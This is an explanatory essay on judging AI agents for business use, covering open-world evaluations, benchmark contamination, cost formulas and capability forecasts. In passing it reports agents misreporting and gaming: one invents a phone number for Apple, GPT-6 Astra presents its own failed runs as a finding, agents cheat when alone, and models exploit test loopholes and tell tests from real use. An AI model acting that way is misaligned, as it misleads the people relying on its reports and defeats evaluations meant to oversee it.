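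A vendor can fairly show its best run in a demonstration if customers will also choose the best of several runs. A designer can ask an agent for ten logos and keep the best, so the best of ten is a reasonable preview. This works only when someone can recognise a good result quickly.

*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis et al., 2026) explains how to make a single case informative. In an open-world evaluation, researchers give an agent a long task, usually in the real world, and study closely what it does. They can help it past obstacles unrelated to the ability they are testing, such as a website asking it to prove it is human, which a benchmark may count as a failure. Some runs are also too expensive to repeat hundreds of times to calculate an average. One Anthropic experiment cost $20,000 for a single run.

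Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent to develop a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent was Claude Opus 4.6, running in a scaffold called OpenClaw. In about 45 minutes it built a breathing-exercise app, wrote a privacy policy, completed Apple's forms and submitted the app for review. Apple's approval came ten days later. The researchers also reported the less impressive details:

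- They had intervened five times. Four of these were unavoidable, because of required approvals, Apple's security rules or a crash in the scaffold. The fifth was necessary because the agent couldn't find login details it already had.
- The agent gave Apple an invented phone number instead of asking for a real one.
- The app's sound switch did nothing, and its App Store screenshot had obvious formatting errors.
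- The run cost about $1,000. Only $25 went on building and submitting the app, and nearly all the rest went on checking whether Apple had replied.
- Setting everything up took eight hours of human work, and the researchers did two dry runs first.

A seller could cut this run into a two-minute video of an agent publishing an app almost by itself. The video would be genuine, but viewers wouldn't find out about the phone number. A company would want to know about it before letting the agent fill in forms for customers or regulators.

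A rehearsed test can still produce good evidence. Kapoor and colleagues recommend dry runs because a fault in the set-up could otherwise ruin the test. They also recommend stating exactly what a success would demonstrate, monitoring the run as it happens, recording every intervention and its reason, publishing the agent's logs and reporting the cost. Almost every earlier open-world evaluation they reviewed lacked at least one important element, such as public logs or a record of interventions.

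The earlier cases show why the details matter. Anthropic's $20,000 experiment produced a compiler, a program that turns source code into a form computers can run. It could compile the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, but the code it produced ran less efficiently than that of a standard compiler with its optimisations turned off. Enthusiasts and critics could both cite this result. In another experiment, researchers asked two agents to train an AI model to work as a general-purpose computer. Both agents cheated when they worked alone, but one succeeded with human guidance. Reporting only the success would have credited the agent with some of the researchers' work.

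Even a well-documented success doesn't establish a success rate. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that results can vary more between runs of one agent than between different agents, so a single run can't show which agent is better. In early 2026, the App Store experiment showed that an agent could publish a simple app with very little help. Apple could reasonably start preparing for large numbers of such apps, but a software company would need many more runs to decide whether to rely on the agent.

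### Questions for the seller

Buyers can make a demonstration much more informative by asking four questions.

If the seller chose the demonstration task, the buyer can bring its own. A finance director could draw 20 invoice batches at random from last month's work and hand them over only when the demonstration begins. The seller could still prepare the agent beforehand, but not for those particular batches.

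The buyer should ask how many runs the seller made, including attempts at other tasks that the seller tried and dropped. If the seller made ten runs and showed one, the buyer should ask about the other nine. If nobody kept count, the demonstration shows that success is possible but not how often to expect it.

Presto's reported rate shows how much a claim about human intervention depends on its wording. The buyer should ask whether anyone, anywhere, entered data, corrected an output, approved a step or restarted the agent, and then check the answer against the full log.

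A seller that has tested its agent properly will have failures to show, and the buyer should ask what failed and how anyone noticed. When Husain and colleagues asked Devin for a simple web page theme, the page looked fine. They discovered that the theme did nothing only when one of them tried to change the colours.

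## Why benchmark scores and results in use differ

The benchmark-to-deployment gap is the difference between an agent's benchmark score and its results in an organisation's own work. Even if an evaluator tests the agent on a fair sample of tasks and counts every failure, the score can be a poor predictor of how the agent will do in a particular company. Scores often overestimate an agent's results in use, but some common features of benchmarks lead to underestimates.

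Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, describe a score as a sum of three parts. In simplified notation:

score = true quality + bias + noise

Testing more tasks reduces the noise in a benchmark score but not the bias. If a model was trained on a benchmark's answers, running it on 5,000 of those tasks instead of 500 only makes the inflated score more precise. The margin of error reported with a score usually covers only noise, so a narrow margin doesn't mean the model will perform as well in use.

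### Repeat reliability

Repeat reliability is the chance that an agent succeeds on all of several attempts at the same task. In 2024, researchers at the software company Sierra published tau-bench, which measures it directly. The agent plays a customer service representative for a shop or an airline. It talks to a customer played by another AI model, looks up and changes records in a database, and must follow a written company policy on matters such as refunds. A program then checks whether the final records are correct.

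The agent attempts each task n times. If it succeeds m times, the chance that k attempts picked at random from those n were all successes is:

C(m, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Pass^k is the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed, averaged over all tasks. Coding benchmarks often report pass@k instead, which is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. As k grows, pass^k falls and pass@k rises, so a buyer needs to check which one a supplier reports.

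OpenAI's GPT-4o, one of the best models in 2024, succeeded on about 61% of the shop tasks in a single attempt, but its pass^8, the chance of succeeding in all eight attempts at the same task, was just under 25%. If every attempt at every task had had an independent 61% chance of success, pass^8 would have been 0.61⁸, or about 2%. The model was therefore much more reliable on some tasks than on others.

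An agent that averages 61% on a benchmark will succeed about 61% of the time on similar work, even if its results vary when it repeats the same task. But that variation affects what a company can do about the other 39%. If the agent always fails on the same kinds of task, the company can learn which ones they are and give them to people, but if the failures are unpredictable, somebody has to check all of the agent's work.

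A company can't assume that the most expensive agent will fail least. *Fable 5 reset the leaderboard. The blind spots didn’t move* describes a newer test, with five runs per task, by Toloka, which sells data and testing services to AI developers. Claude Fable 5 was the most reliable model, at $4.24 per task. Claude Opus 4.7 ($7.22) and GPT-5.5 ($5.39) cost more and were less reliable. Several cheap models, including DeepSeek V4 at $0.40, achieved much of Fable 5's reliability.

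### Missing context

A benchmark task usually comes with all the information the agent needs. In a company, some of that information is in policy documents that contradict each other, and some is known only to a colleague.

Toloka found that agents struggle even when they are given the company policy. When two models from different labs failed the same task, they made at least one identical error in 71% of cases, compared with a baseline of 30%. Toloka attributes this to shared weaknesses in how current agents read company policy. If that's right, switching suppliers won't fix the problem. Having one lab's model check another's work will also catch fewer errors than it would if the models failed independently.

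In October 2026, Epoch AI tested agents on its own work and gave them realistic context. The tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Mantell and Stewart report that each model received about as much context as a new employee would, along with a workspace and a Google account. The models had one attempt at each task and no human help.

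The two top-scoring models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the grading criteria on average, but Hong and colleagues think these may have been the easier criteria. They write that the institute would have rejected or revised every piece of this work if a person had submitted it. If Epoch AI had counted only acceptable work, as RLI does, the same results would have scored close to zero.

The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that involved judgement. Two of the failures show how much harder some are to catch than others:

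- Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's style but designed a graphic with far too much information in it. Anyone who looked at the graphic could see the problem.
- GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their token budget, the amount of text they could produce, too low. As a result, 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. A manager who read only the write-up could easily have believed it.

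The models had the context a new employee would have, so missing documents can't fully explain why they fell short. But a new employee can also ask questions and revise a draft after comments. The test allowed neither, so it can't show how much of the shortfall came from those restrictions.

Hong reported in November that Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra also fell short of Epoch AI's standard for an employee. OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, promises "professional outputs that match industry standards". Epoch AI's result is evidence against that claim for this kind of research work. It doesn't refute the claim for other industries, because Epoch AI is a single institute with its own tasks and house style.

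Parts of the work can be automated even when no model meets the overall standard. Epoch AI removed a basic chart-making task from the evaluation because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and it now partly automates that step in its daily work. Removing a task that AI can do lowers the average, so the 65% somewhat understates how much of the original task set the models could handle.

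### Graders that accept unusable work

SWE-bench Verified was for a long time the best-known test of coding agents. It consists of 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. The agent receives a description of a problem and the code as it was before the problem was fixed, then writes a change. One set of automated tests checks that the change solves the problem, and another checks that it hasn't broken anything that worked before, as Epoch AI explains in an earlier review.

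METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, examined whether changes that pass these tests are good enough to use. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, it asked four maintainers, who decide which changes go into a project, to review 296 AI-written changes to three of the projects. The agents that wrote the changes dated from mid-2024 to the second half of 2025.

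METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the benchmark's tests. The share ranged from half to two-thirds depending on the model, according to LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human*. daily.dev's summary of the study, published under the same title, puts the average difference between the maintainers' acceptance rate and the automated score at 24 percentage points. Some of the rejected changes were badly written, some broke unrelated code, and some didn't properly solve the problem.

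Maintainers also reject some work by people, and they don't always agree with one another. METR therefore had them judge human-written changes too, as a baseline. For example, if maintainers accepted 70% of the human changes and 35% of the AI's, the AI's adjusted score would be 35/70, or 50%. The finding that about half of the passing changes were unusable already includes this kind of adjustment.

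Unlike human developers, the agents had no chance to revise their work after comments, so METR doesn't treat the result as a basic limit on what they could do. But it is a good estimate of what a company would have got in 2025 if it had let these agents merge any code that passed its tests. Coding agents have since improved, and newer benchmarks such as FrontierCode 2.0 are designed to measure usable code directly.

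An agent can also pass a test by exploiting a fault in it. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often find loopholes in evaluations and distinguish tests from real use. They are mainly concerned that safety tests could miss dangerous abilities. For a buyer, an exploited loophole means the agent earned part of its score without doing the work.

### Training on the test

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified to measure its best models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the benchmark was increasingly contaminated, meaning models had seen its problems or solutions in training. The tasks come from public projects, so the original fixes are on the internet, where AI developers collect much of their training data. A model that remembers a fix can pass the task without being able to solve a similar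 problem in a company's private code.

OpenAI also found that many tests rejected correct solutions. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were holding it back. It examined the tasks that models often failed, about 27.6% of the benchmark, and found that at least 59.4% of these had faulty tests. That makes at least

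0.276 × 0.594 ≈ 16%

of the whole benchmark. A model that wrote correct code for every task but failed all the faulty tests would score no more than about 84%. The best score was already close to that. To go much higher, a model would have to match details that the tests demanded but the task description didn't, which is easier for a model that remembers the original fix. Near the top of the scale, a higher score could therefore be a sign of better memory as much as better programming.

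Contamination makes scores too high and faulty tests make them too low. METR's study also found that code that passes the tests may still be unusable. An 80% score on SWE-bench Verified in early 2026 therefore overestimated how much code a maintainer would accept, but could have underestimated how often the code worked. Buyers have no simple way to correct for these errors.

Even specialists took time to discover the faults. Epoch AI once estimated that only 5% to 10% of the tasks were flawed, but now rates the entire benchmark as "Flawed". OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, but faulty tests aren't limited to one benchmark. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise*, a later audit of coding evaluations, explains that developers write tests to confirm one particular change. Such tests can reject other changes that solve the problem equally well.

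Esposito and Zhang argue that contamination affects easy tasks most, because these are more likely to appear word for word in training data. As models improve, easy tasks also stop being useful for comparing them, since every good model passes. Most of the remaining information comes from tasks close to the limit of what models can do. Two models with nearly the same overall score may therefore differ a lot on the hard tasks, and a company that needs a model for hard tasks should compare those results.

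### Checking and integration

A benchmark score doesn't include the time people spend preparing instructions, waiting for the agent and checking its work. METR measured the combined effect in a randomised trial in early 2025. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI on. They took 19% longer with AI. Before the trial they expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had done so by 20%.

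METR did not find the slowdown again in a follow-up with newer tools, which it reported in February 2026. Developers from the original trial needed about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits needed about 4% less, though both estimates were compatible with no effect. METR thought it was probably underestimating the benefit, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI and either declined to take part or withheld the tasks where AI would have helped most.

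The developers in the original trial misjudged their own speed, which is still a useful warning because better tools don't necessarily make people better at judging it. An executive who asks employees whether AI saves them time may get a sincere answer that is wrong by a wide margin, so measuring how long jobs take is more reliable.

Long delays can also make a strong model impractical. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 took more than four minutes to produce its first word in Artificial Analysis's tests. That delay is acceptable for overnight work, such as analysing a large collection of legal documents, but not for a customer waiting on the phone. O'Shei recommends using such models only when faster and cheaper ones fail. A company that does this will get its results from a mixture of models, so the top model's score won't describe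 its system.

### Twenty-eight deployments

The gap extends beyond agents. Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, reviewed 28 cases in education, healthcare, software engineering and law in which AI systems did well on standard measures but disappointed in use. They group the causes into three kinds of failure.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy displacement | People treat something easy to measure as if it were what they wanted | Code that passed tests often had security flaws, which appeared in nearly 40% of solutions |
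| Temporal collapse | People mistake success with AI's help for a lasting improvement | Students completed tasks with a chatbot, but this didn't show they could use the skill elsewhere |
| Distributional concealment | A good average hides poor results for some groups or places | IBM's Watson did not perform as well at new sites |

One example is a model from the health software company Epic that warned hospitals about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model did well in internal validation, but in use it missed 67% of sepsis cases, even though it raised alerts for 18% of patients.

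Mondal and Bhardwaj propose measuring utility instead, which they define as the change in what a person can do because of the AI:

utility = capability after using the AI − capability before

Mondal and Bhardwaj use the example of an invented company considering a coding assistant for 5,000 engineers. The seller reports an 89% pass@k score and says engineers close tickets 32% faster. Mondal and Bhardwaj would also ask how the assistant affects junior engineers' skills and the security team's workload, and whether the software improves for its users. They would report results separately for each group, because an average could hide harm to one group.

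The paper's 28 cases are good evidence that a high score can go with poor results, but they were chosen to illustrate an argument, so they can't show how often this happens. Several involve older prediction systems, such as the Epic model and COMPAS, which scores criminal defendants' risk of reoffending. These systems don't generate text or carry out tasks, so their failures may be weak evidence about today's agents. The point about lost skills does apply to companies that use agents, because employees who check an agent's work but stop doing such work themselves may become worse at spotting its mistakes.

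### Why scores can be too low

A weak scaffold can hide a model's abilities. MindStudio, which runs a platform for building agents, discusses an example from the launch of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI reported a score of 99.9% on the ARC Prize team's interactive reasoning test, using an adapter that let the model keep its reasoning from one step to the next. If OpenAI's products normally do this too, a test without the adapter would underestimate what customers get. But OpenAI compared the result with older models' scores from less favourable conditions, so the difference exaggerates how much the model itself improved.

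Scaffold changes also make scores hard to compare over time. Epoch AI significantly upgraded its scaffold for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, so scores from before and after that date aren't directly comparable. The rise in RLI scores is hard to interpret for the same reason.

Small budgets can have a similar effect. An evaluator running hundreds of tasks may allow only a few dollars for each, while a company with one valuable job could reasonably spend hundreds of dollars on it.

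Many benchmarks also prohibit human help, though companies rarely have to. Suppose an agent succeeds on its own with probability p, a reviewer notices a share d of its failures, and one round of comments is enough to fix a share r of those. The success rate with a reviewer is:

p + (1 − p) × d × r

With p = 41%, d = 95% and r = 50%, this comes to 69%. The value of r is invented, and it will be close to zero for some kinds of work. An agent that can't build a sound 3D model, for example, may not be able to repair one either. But a company that plans to review drafts and send them back should expect to accept a larger share of the work than the unattended score suggests, and it also has to pay for the reviewer's time.

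### What a job costs with an agent

A success rate alone can't show whether an agent is worth using. The company also needs to know what it spends on each attempt and what happens when the agent fails. The calculation uses six quantities:

- c, the cost of running the agent on one job
- v, the checking cost, meaning the human time and money spent finding out whether the output is acceptable
- p, the agent's success rate
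- d, the detection rate, or the share of failures that checking catches before they do harm
- h, the cost of having a person do the job
- L, the loss from a failure that checking misses

The company pays c and v on every job. With probability p the work is good and there is nothing more to pay, assuming that checking never rejects good work. With probability 1 − p the agent fails. If the checker catches the failure, a person does the job again at a cost of h. Otherwise the company suffers the loss L. The expected cost per job is therefore:

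c + v + (1 − p)[d × h + (1 − d) × L]

Suppose a job costs $600 when a person does it, close to the $633 average for an RLI project. The agent costs $50 per attempt, which is plausible because Fable 5.2 averaged $26.54 per task in the tests O'Shei describes, and RLI's testers allowed up to $150 for Fable 5. Checking costs $60, and a missed failure costs $3,000 in refunds, repairs and lost business.

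With a detection rate of 95%, the average cost of a failure is:

0.95 × $600 + 0.05 × $3,000 = $720

An agent that succeeds on 41% of jobs fails on 59%, so the expected cost per job is $50 + $60 + 0.59 × $720, or about $535. Using the agent saves the company about $65 per job, even though it fails more often than it succeeds.

| Success rate | Detection rate | Expected cost per job | Compared with a person |
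|---|---|---|---|
| 41% | 95% | $535 | $65 cheaper |
| 41% | 80% | $747 | $147 dearer |
| 2.5% | 95% | $812 | $212 dearer |

The success rates of 2.5% and 41% match the best RLI scores of October 2025 and November 2026. With good checking, that improvement turns a clear loss into a modest saving, but at an 80% detection rate the better agent still loses money.

The saving is small enough that a few omissions matter. If the checker wrongly rejects 10% of the good work, the agent's cost rises by 0.41 × 0.10 × $600, or about $25 per job. A company that spends $100,000 connecting the agent to its systems needs about 1,530 jobs, at a saving of $65 each, to earn that back. But the formula may also understate the saving, because it assumes that people never make mistakes and counts the full $600 for a failed job even if the person can reuse part of the agent's draft.

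### The break-even success rate

The break-even success rate is the rate above which using the agent costs less than having a person do the work. Setting the expected cost equal to h and solving for p gives:

p* = 1 − (h − c − v) / [d × h + (1 − d) × L]

In the example, h − c − v is $490. If checking catches 95% of failures, the break-even rate is 1 − 490/720, or about 32%. If it catches 80%, the break-even rate is 1 − 490/1,080, or about 55%. If it caught every failure, the formula would reduce to (c + v)/h, which is 18%.

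Other kinds of work have very different break-even rates.

| Job | c | v | h | L | d | Break-even success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | $50 | $60 | $600 | $3,000 | 95% | 32% |
| The same job with weaker checking | $50 | $60 | $600 | $3,000 | 80% | 55% |
| A smaller job | $50 | $60 | $200 | $1,000 | 95% | 63% |
| A logo that anyone can judge at a glance | $5 | $5 | $600 | $3,000 | 100% | 2% |
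| A job where a missed error is very expensive | $50 | $60 | $600 | $50,000 | 80% | 95% |

An agent that succeeds only 2.5% of the time would still be worth trying on the logo, though it would save just $5 per job. On the job where a missed error costs $50,000, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time would cost $1,158 on average, nearly twice as much as a person. The success rate alone therefore doesn't determine whether an agent is worth using.

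The smaller job has a high break-even rate because running and checking the agent costs more than half of the $200 that a person would. Companies often start with small jobs because they seem safest. That may be sensible for a pilot, but small jobs can also be the hardest to save money on.

A company that lets the agent work unattended saves the checking cost but misses every failure, so each job costs c + (1 − p) × L. With the original figures, this is cheaper than a person once the agent succeeds more than about 82% of the time. But until the success rate passes 97%, it is cheaper still to have somebody check the agent's work and catch 95% of the failures. An executive who compares an unattended agent only with the existing staff could overlook this cheaper option.

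All these calculations depend on the agent's success rate on the company's own work, which can differ from the published score for any of the reasons that benchmark and deployment results differ. If staff catch 95% of failures, the example's saving disappears when the agent succeeds on 30% of the company's jobs instead of 41%. The detection rate is just as important and harder to find, because benchmarks don't report how many of an agent's failures a customer's staff would notice. At a 41% success rate, the company in the example needs to catch at least 90% of failures to break even. It could estimate its detection rate by putting known errors into a batch of work and counting how many the checkers find.

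Better models may also make checking harder. Mollick finds that Fable 5.2's remaining weaknesses are no longer simple errors. Suppose a new model raises the success rate in the example from 41% to 60%, but its mistakes are subtle enough to lower the detection rate from 95% to 80%. The company's expected cost per job would then rise slightly, from $535 to $542.

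## Deciding on expected progress instead of present scores

An executive can know that agents fail most of a benchmark today and still plan to hand work over to them. The best defence of such a plan has three steps:

1. A reorganisation takes a year or more, because the company has to connect software, tidy its records, rewrite procedures and retrain staff.
2. Agents will be much better by the time it finishes.
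3. The company should therefore plan around the success rate it expects then, instead of today's.

Recent history supports the second step. A company that began a reorganisation in October 2025, when the best agent completed 2.5% of Remote Labor Index (RLI) projects, would have finished around when Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%. Progress may also be speeding up. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports an estimate that Anthropic's scores on one index have risen almost twice as fast since October 2025 as they did before. The cause is uncertain, and outsiders can't check much of the case for acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

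The first step holds for only part of a reorganisation. Connecting an agent to old accounting software may well take a year. Dismissing people takes a couple of months, even in a US mass layoff, where federal law generally requires 60 days' notice. A company can start the slow work now and delay any layoffs until it has seen agents do the job. So the argument justifies early preparation much better than early dismissals.

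### Four curves through the same two scores

The third step requires a forecast, and a forecast from the RLI scores depends heavily on the choice of curve. The best score rose 16.5-fold in about twelve months, partly because the testers improved the agents' working conditions. That is roughly one doubling every three months. If the doubling continued, the score would pass 100% within about four months, which is impossible.

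An S-shaped (logistic) curve avoids this problem because it flattens as it approaches a ceiling. If the ceiling is 100% and p is the score, ln(p / (1 − p)) rises by the same amount every month. It was −3.66 at 2.5% and −0.35 at 41.3%, a rise of about 0.28 a month. At that rate, the score would reach 80% (a value of 1.39) about six months after it was 41.3%, and 95% (2.94) after about twelve months.

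Other curves pass through the same two points. The score could rise in a straight line, or level off early because some projects need skills that agents don't acquire. The table includes two thresholds from the earlier example of a $600 job, where an agent became cheaper than a person at a success rate of 55% with weak checking and about 82% when working unattended.

| Curve | Score after 6 months | Score after 12 months | Time to reach 55% | Time to reach 82% |
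|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued doubling | Impossible | Impossible | 1 month | 3 months |
| Logistic, ceiling of 100% | 79% | 95% | 2 months | 7 months |
| Straight line | 61% | 80% | 4 months | 13 months |
| Logistic, ceiling of 60% | 56% | 59% | 5 months | Never |

None of these four curves is a forecast. They all reach 55% within five months, so which one is right matters less if a company plans to check the agent's work. A company that plans to let the agent work unattended might get what it needs in spring, in a year's time or never, depending on which curve is right.

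The scores in between are inconclusive. The logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% gives a best score of about 6% for February 2026 and 20% for July. The actual scores were 4.17% and 15.8%, so growth since July has been faster than the curve implies, unless easier test conditions explain the November result. A straight line fits the past scores much worse, but it could still describe the next few months because the middle of a logistic curve is nearly straight.

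### METR's time horizons

The best-known evidence of rapid progress is a chart from METR, the research organisation that ran the coding studies. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, researchers and businesspeople share it widely, often to suggest that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers.

The chart shows each model's time horizon, which is the length of task that the model is predicted to complete with a given probability, usually 50%. The length is the time a human expert needs, and the agent itself may be much faster. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR first estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, mostly by paying people to do it. It then runs the agent on every task and fits a logistic curve to the results:

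P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / H)^β)

Here t is the human time for the task, H is the 50% time horizon (the task length at which the predicted chance of success is one half), and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Success rates on individual tasks of length H can be far from one half. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

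METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, on November 20, 2026. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks they can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

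The choice of period changes the forecast considerably. In January, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 196 days over its full data. A 40-hour horizon would grow to about 145 hours in a year at that pace, and to about 400 hours at the recent pace. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the January figures, projected that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, but the November update shows no sign of a slowdown yet.

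Individual measurements are also imprecise. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake that had inflated recent models' horizons, lowering some by up to 20%. The November update added much longer tasks, but most of the figures for how long they take humans are estimates.

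Equal multiples may not represent equal progress either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes, but beyond 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

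The more serious problem for an executive is that the measure may not apply to the company's work. The formula assumes that agents succeed less often on tasks that take humans longer, but the Center for AI Safety found that this isn't true on RLI. In that case β is zero or negative, and no task length separates the tasks an agent usually completes from those it usually fails. The scores are also lower than the formula predicts. The median RLI project takes a professional 11.5 hours, so an agent with a horizon of a working week should complete well over half of the projects, but GPT-6 Astra completes 20.8%.

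METR itself doesn't present the horizon as a measure of which jobs AI can automate. Most of its tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and have clear instructions and automatic scoring. Its human times are also closer to a new hire's than to those of someone who knows the project, so an employee who has run the same accounts system for ten years might finish a "two-hour" task in twenty minutes.

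### Why progress may not carry over to a company's work

AI developers can train models most easily on work that a program can check, such as code and mathematics. Epoch AI found that recent acceleration was concentrated in these areas and might not extend to others. Some of METR's new tasks require judgement. In one, models designed tests of AI for METR's researchers, who found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models are also improving at work that requires judgement. METR rated Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". But the update has too few such tasks to establish how fast models are improving at them.

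Results vary widely even within one company. OpenAI reported that its agents complete 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (Udinmwen, 2026), the agents succeed on 79% of checks on training runs but fail 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model. An executive who applied the average to every team would overestimate the agents in some and underestimate them in others.

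In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's chart with data on tasks that OpenAI and Google employees gave to agents. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Faisal puts OpenAI's horizon at about 16 minutes and Google's at about 9.

If the gap stayed constant, the company could still rely on expected progress by postponing its plan. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at 3.6 months each, performance on real work would trail the benchmark by about 18 months. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolated horizons did. If that continues, the delay will keep getting longer.

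The exact ratios are somewhat uncertain because the comparison relies on a separate capability index to estimate METR horizons, and employees may have given agents some tasks that nobody could complete. Still, OpenAI agrees that its models do worse on employees' tasks than on METR's original ones.

Researchers also replace benchmarks when agents become good at them, which makes it hard to translate a trend in scores into a share of work that agents can do. Import AI reports that the best scores on OSWorld, a test of operating a computer, rose from about 30% in July 2025 to about 75% in June 2026. Researchers then released a version whose median task takes a person 1.6 hours instead of two minutes, and the best agent scored 20.6%. A company that had forecast "90% by autumn" from the first version could have been right about the test but wrong about its own longer tasks. Agents have since improved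 quickly on the longer tasks too, so the lower score was no reason to expect progress to stop.

### What happened to earlier forecasts

In November 2016, the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He expected deep learning to outperform them within five years, or possibly ten. In 2025, US radiology training programmes offered a record 1,208 places, according to Deena Mousa's article *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. *The New York Times* reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic employed 55% more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly and meant only image analysis.

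AI did become useful for analysing images, but radiologists also talk to doctors and patients, decide which scans to do and take responsibility for the result. Faster reading can also increase demand for scans. US radiologists train for about five years after medical school, so if medical schools had followed the advice, the shortage would have appeared years later and taken years to fix.

The promises about agents in 2025 fared somewhat better. That January, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman wrote in the essay *Reflections* that the first agents might "join the workforce" that year and "materially change the output of companies". That month, Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg told the podcaster Joe Rogan that Meta and other companies would probably have an AI in 2025 that could work as a mid-level engineer.

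Many programmers did start using agents that year, but agents failed almost all RLI projects that October, and most executives in the NBER survey that winter had seen no effect of AI on productivity. A company that had planned its 2025 staffing around these promises would have been short of people, even though agents improved greatly the following year.

Other forecasts have been too low. In January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be no more than about 40 hours. By early March, Cotra considered this much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours. The November figure of about a working week is well above the first prediction and below the second, although METR had changed its tasks in between. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, by its own measurements, the company met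 its goal of an automated "research intern" by September 2026.

These are famous cases, so they can't show how often forecasts fail. But they suggest that predicting what AI can do on a well-defined task is different from predicting what happens to jobs, and a layoff depends on both predictions. Recent forecasts of AI's performance on such tasks have sometimes been too low, while these forecasts about jobs and company output were premature.

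### The value of waiting

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) explains why a decision can have a positive expected value and still be a mistake. Their argument applies when a decision is hard to reverse, its results are uncertain, and waiting would bring useful information. In that case, acting now gives up the chance to decide later with better knowledge. Economists call this chance a real option because it resembles a financial option, which gives its owner the right to buy something without requiring them to buy it.

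Suppose a company is deciding whether to cut ten jobs. The calculation uses four quantities:

- q, the probability that agents will be able to do the work in a year
- G, the total saving if the company cuts now and the agents can do the work
- B, the loss if the company cuts now and they can't
- D, the part of the saving that the company loses by waiting a year

Cutting now is worth qG − (1 − q)B on average. If the company waits, it cuts only if the agents turn out to be good enough, so waiting is worth q(G − D). Cutting now is the better choice only if:

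q > B / (B + D)

Suppose the ten jobs cost $1 million a year. If agents can do the work, cutting the jobs now would save $3 million over the planning period, and waiting would reduce this by $1 million. If agents can't do it, cutting now would cost $3 million in rehiring, training and lost customers. For an executive who puts the probability that agents can do the work at 60%, cutting now has an expected gain of $600,000, but waiting has an expected gain of $1.2 million. Cutting now is the better choice only if the probability is above 75%.

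This assumes that a year's wait fully settles the question. If the company would know little more by then, the option to wait is worth less. Waiting may also cost more than the delayed savings, for example if a competitor uses the year to win the company's customers. If D were $5 million, a probability of 38% would be enough. An executive who makes this argument should be able to estimate the cost of waiting.

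### The case for investing early

A company that postpones layoffs can still invest in new procedures, training and better data. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, 2021) argues that a major new technology pays off only after companies make complementary investments like these. Much of this investment doesn't appear in the accounts as an asset. The company pays for the work before it brings in extra sales, so measured productivity falls or grows more slowly at first. Later the investment raises output and measured productivity grows faster, which produces a J-shaped curve on a graph.

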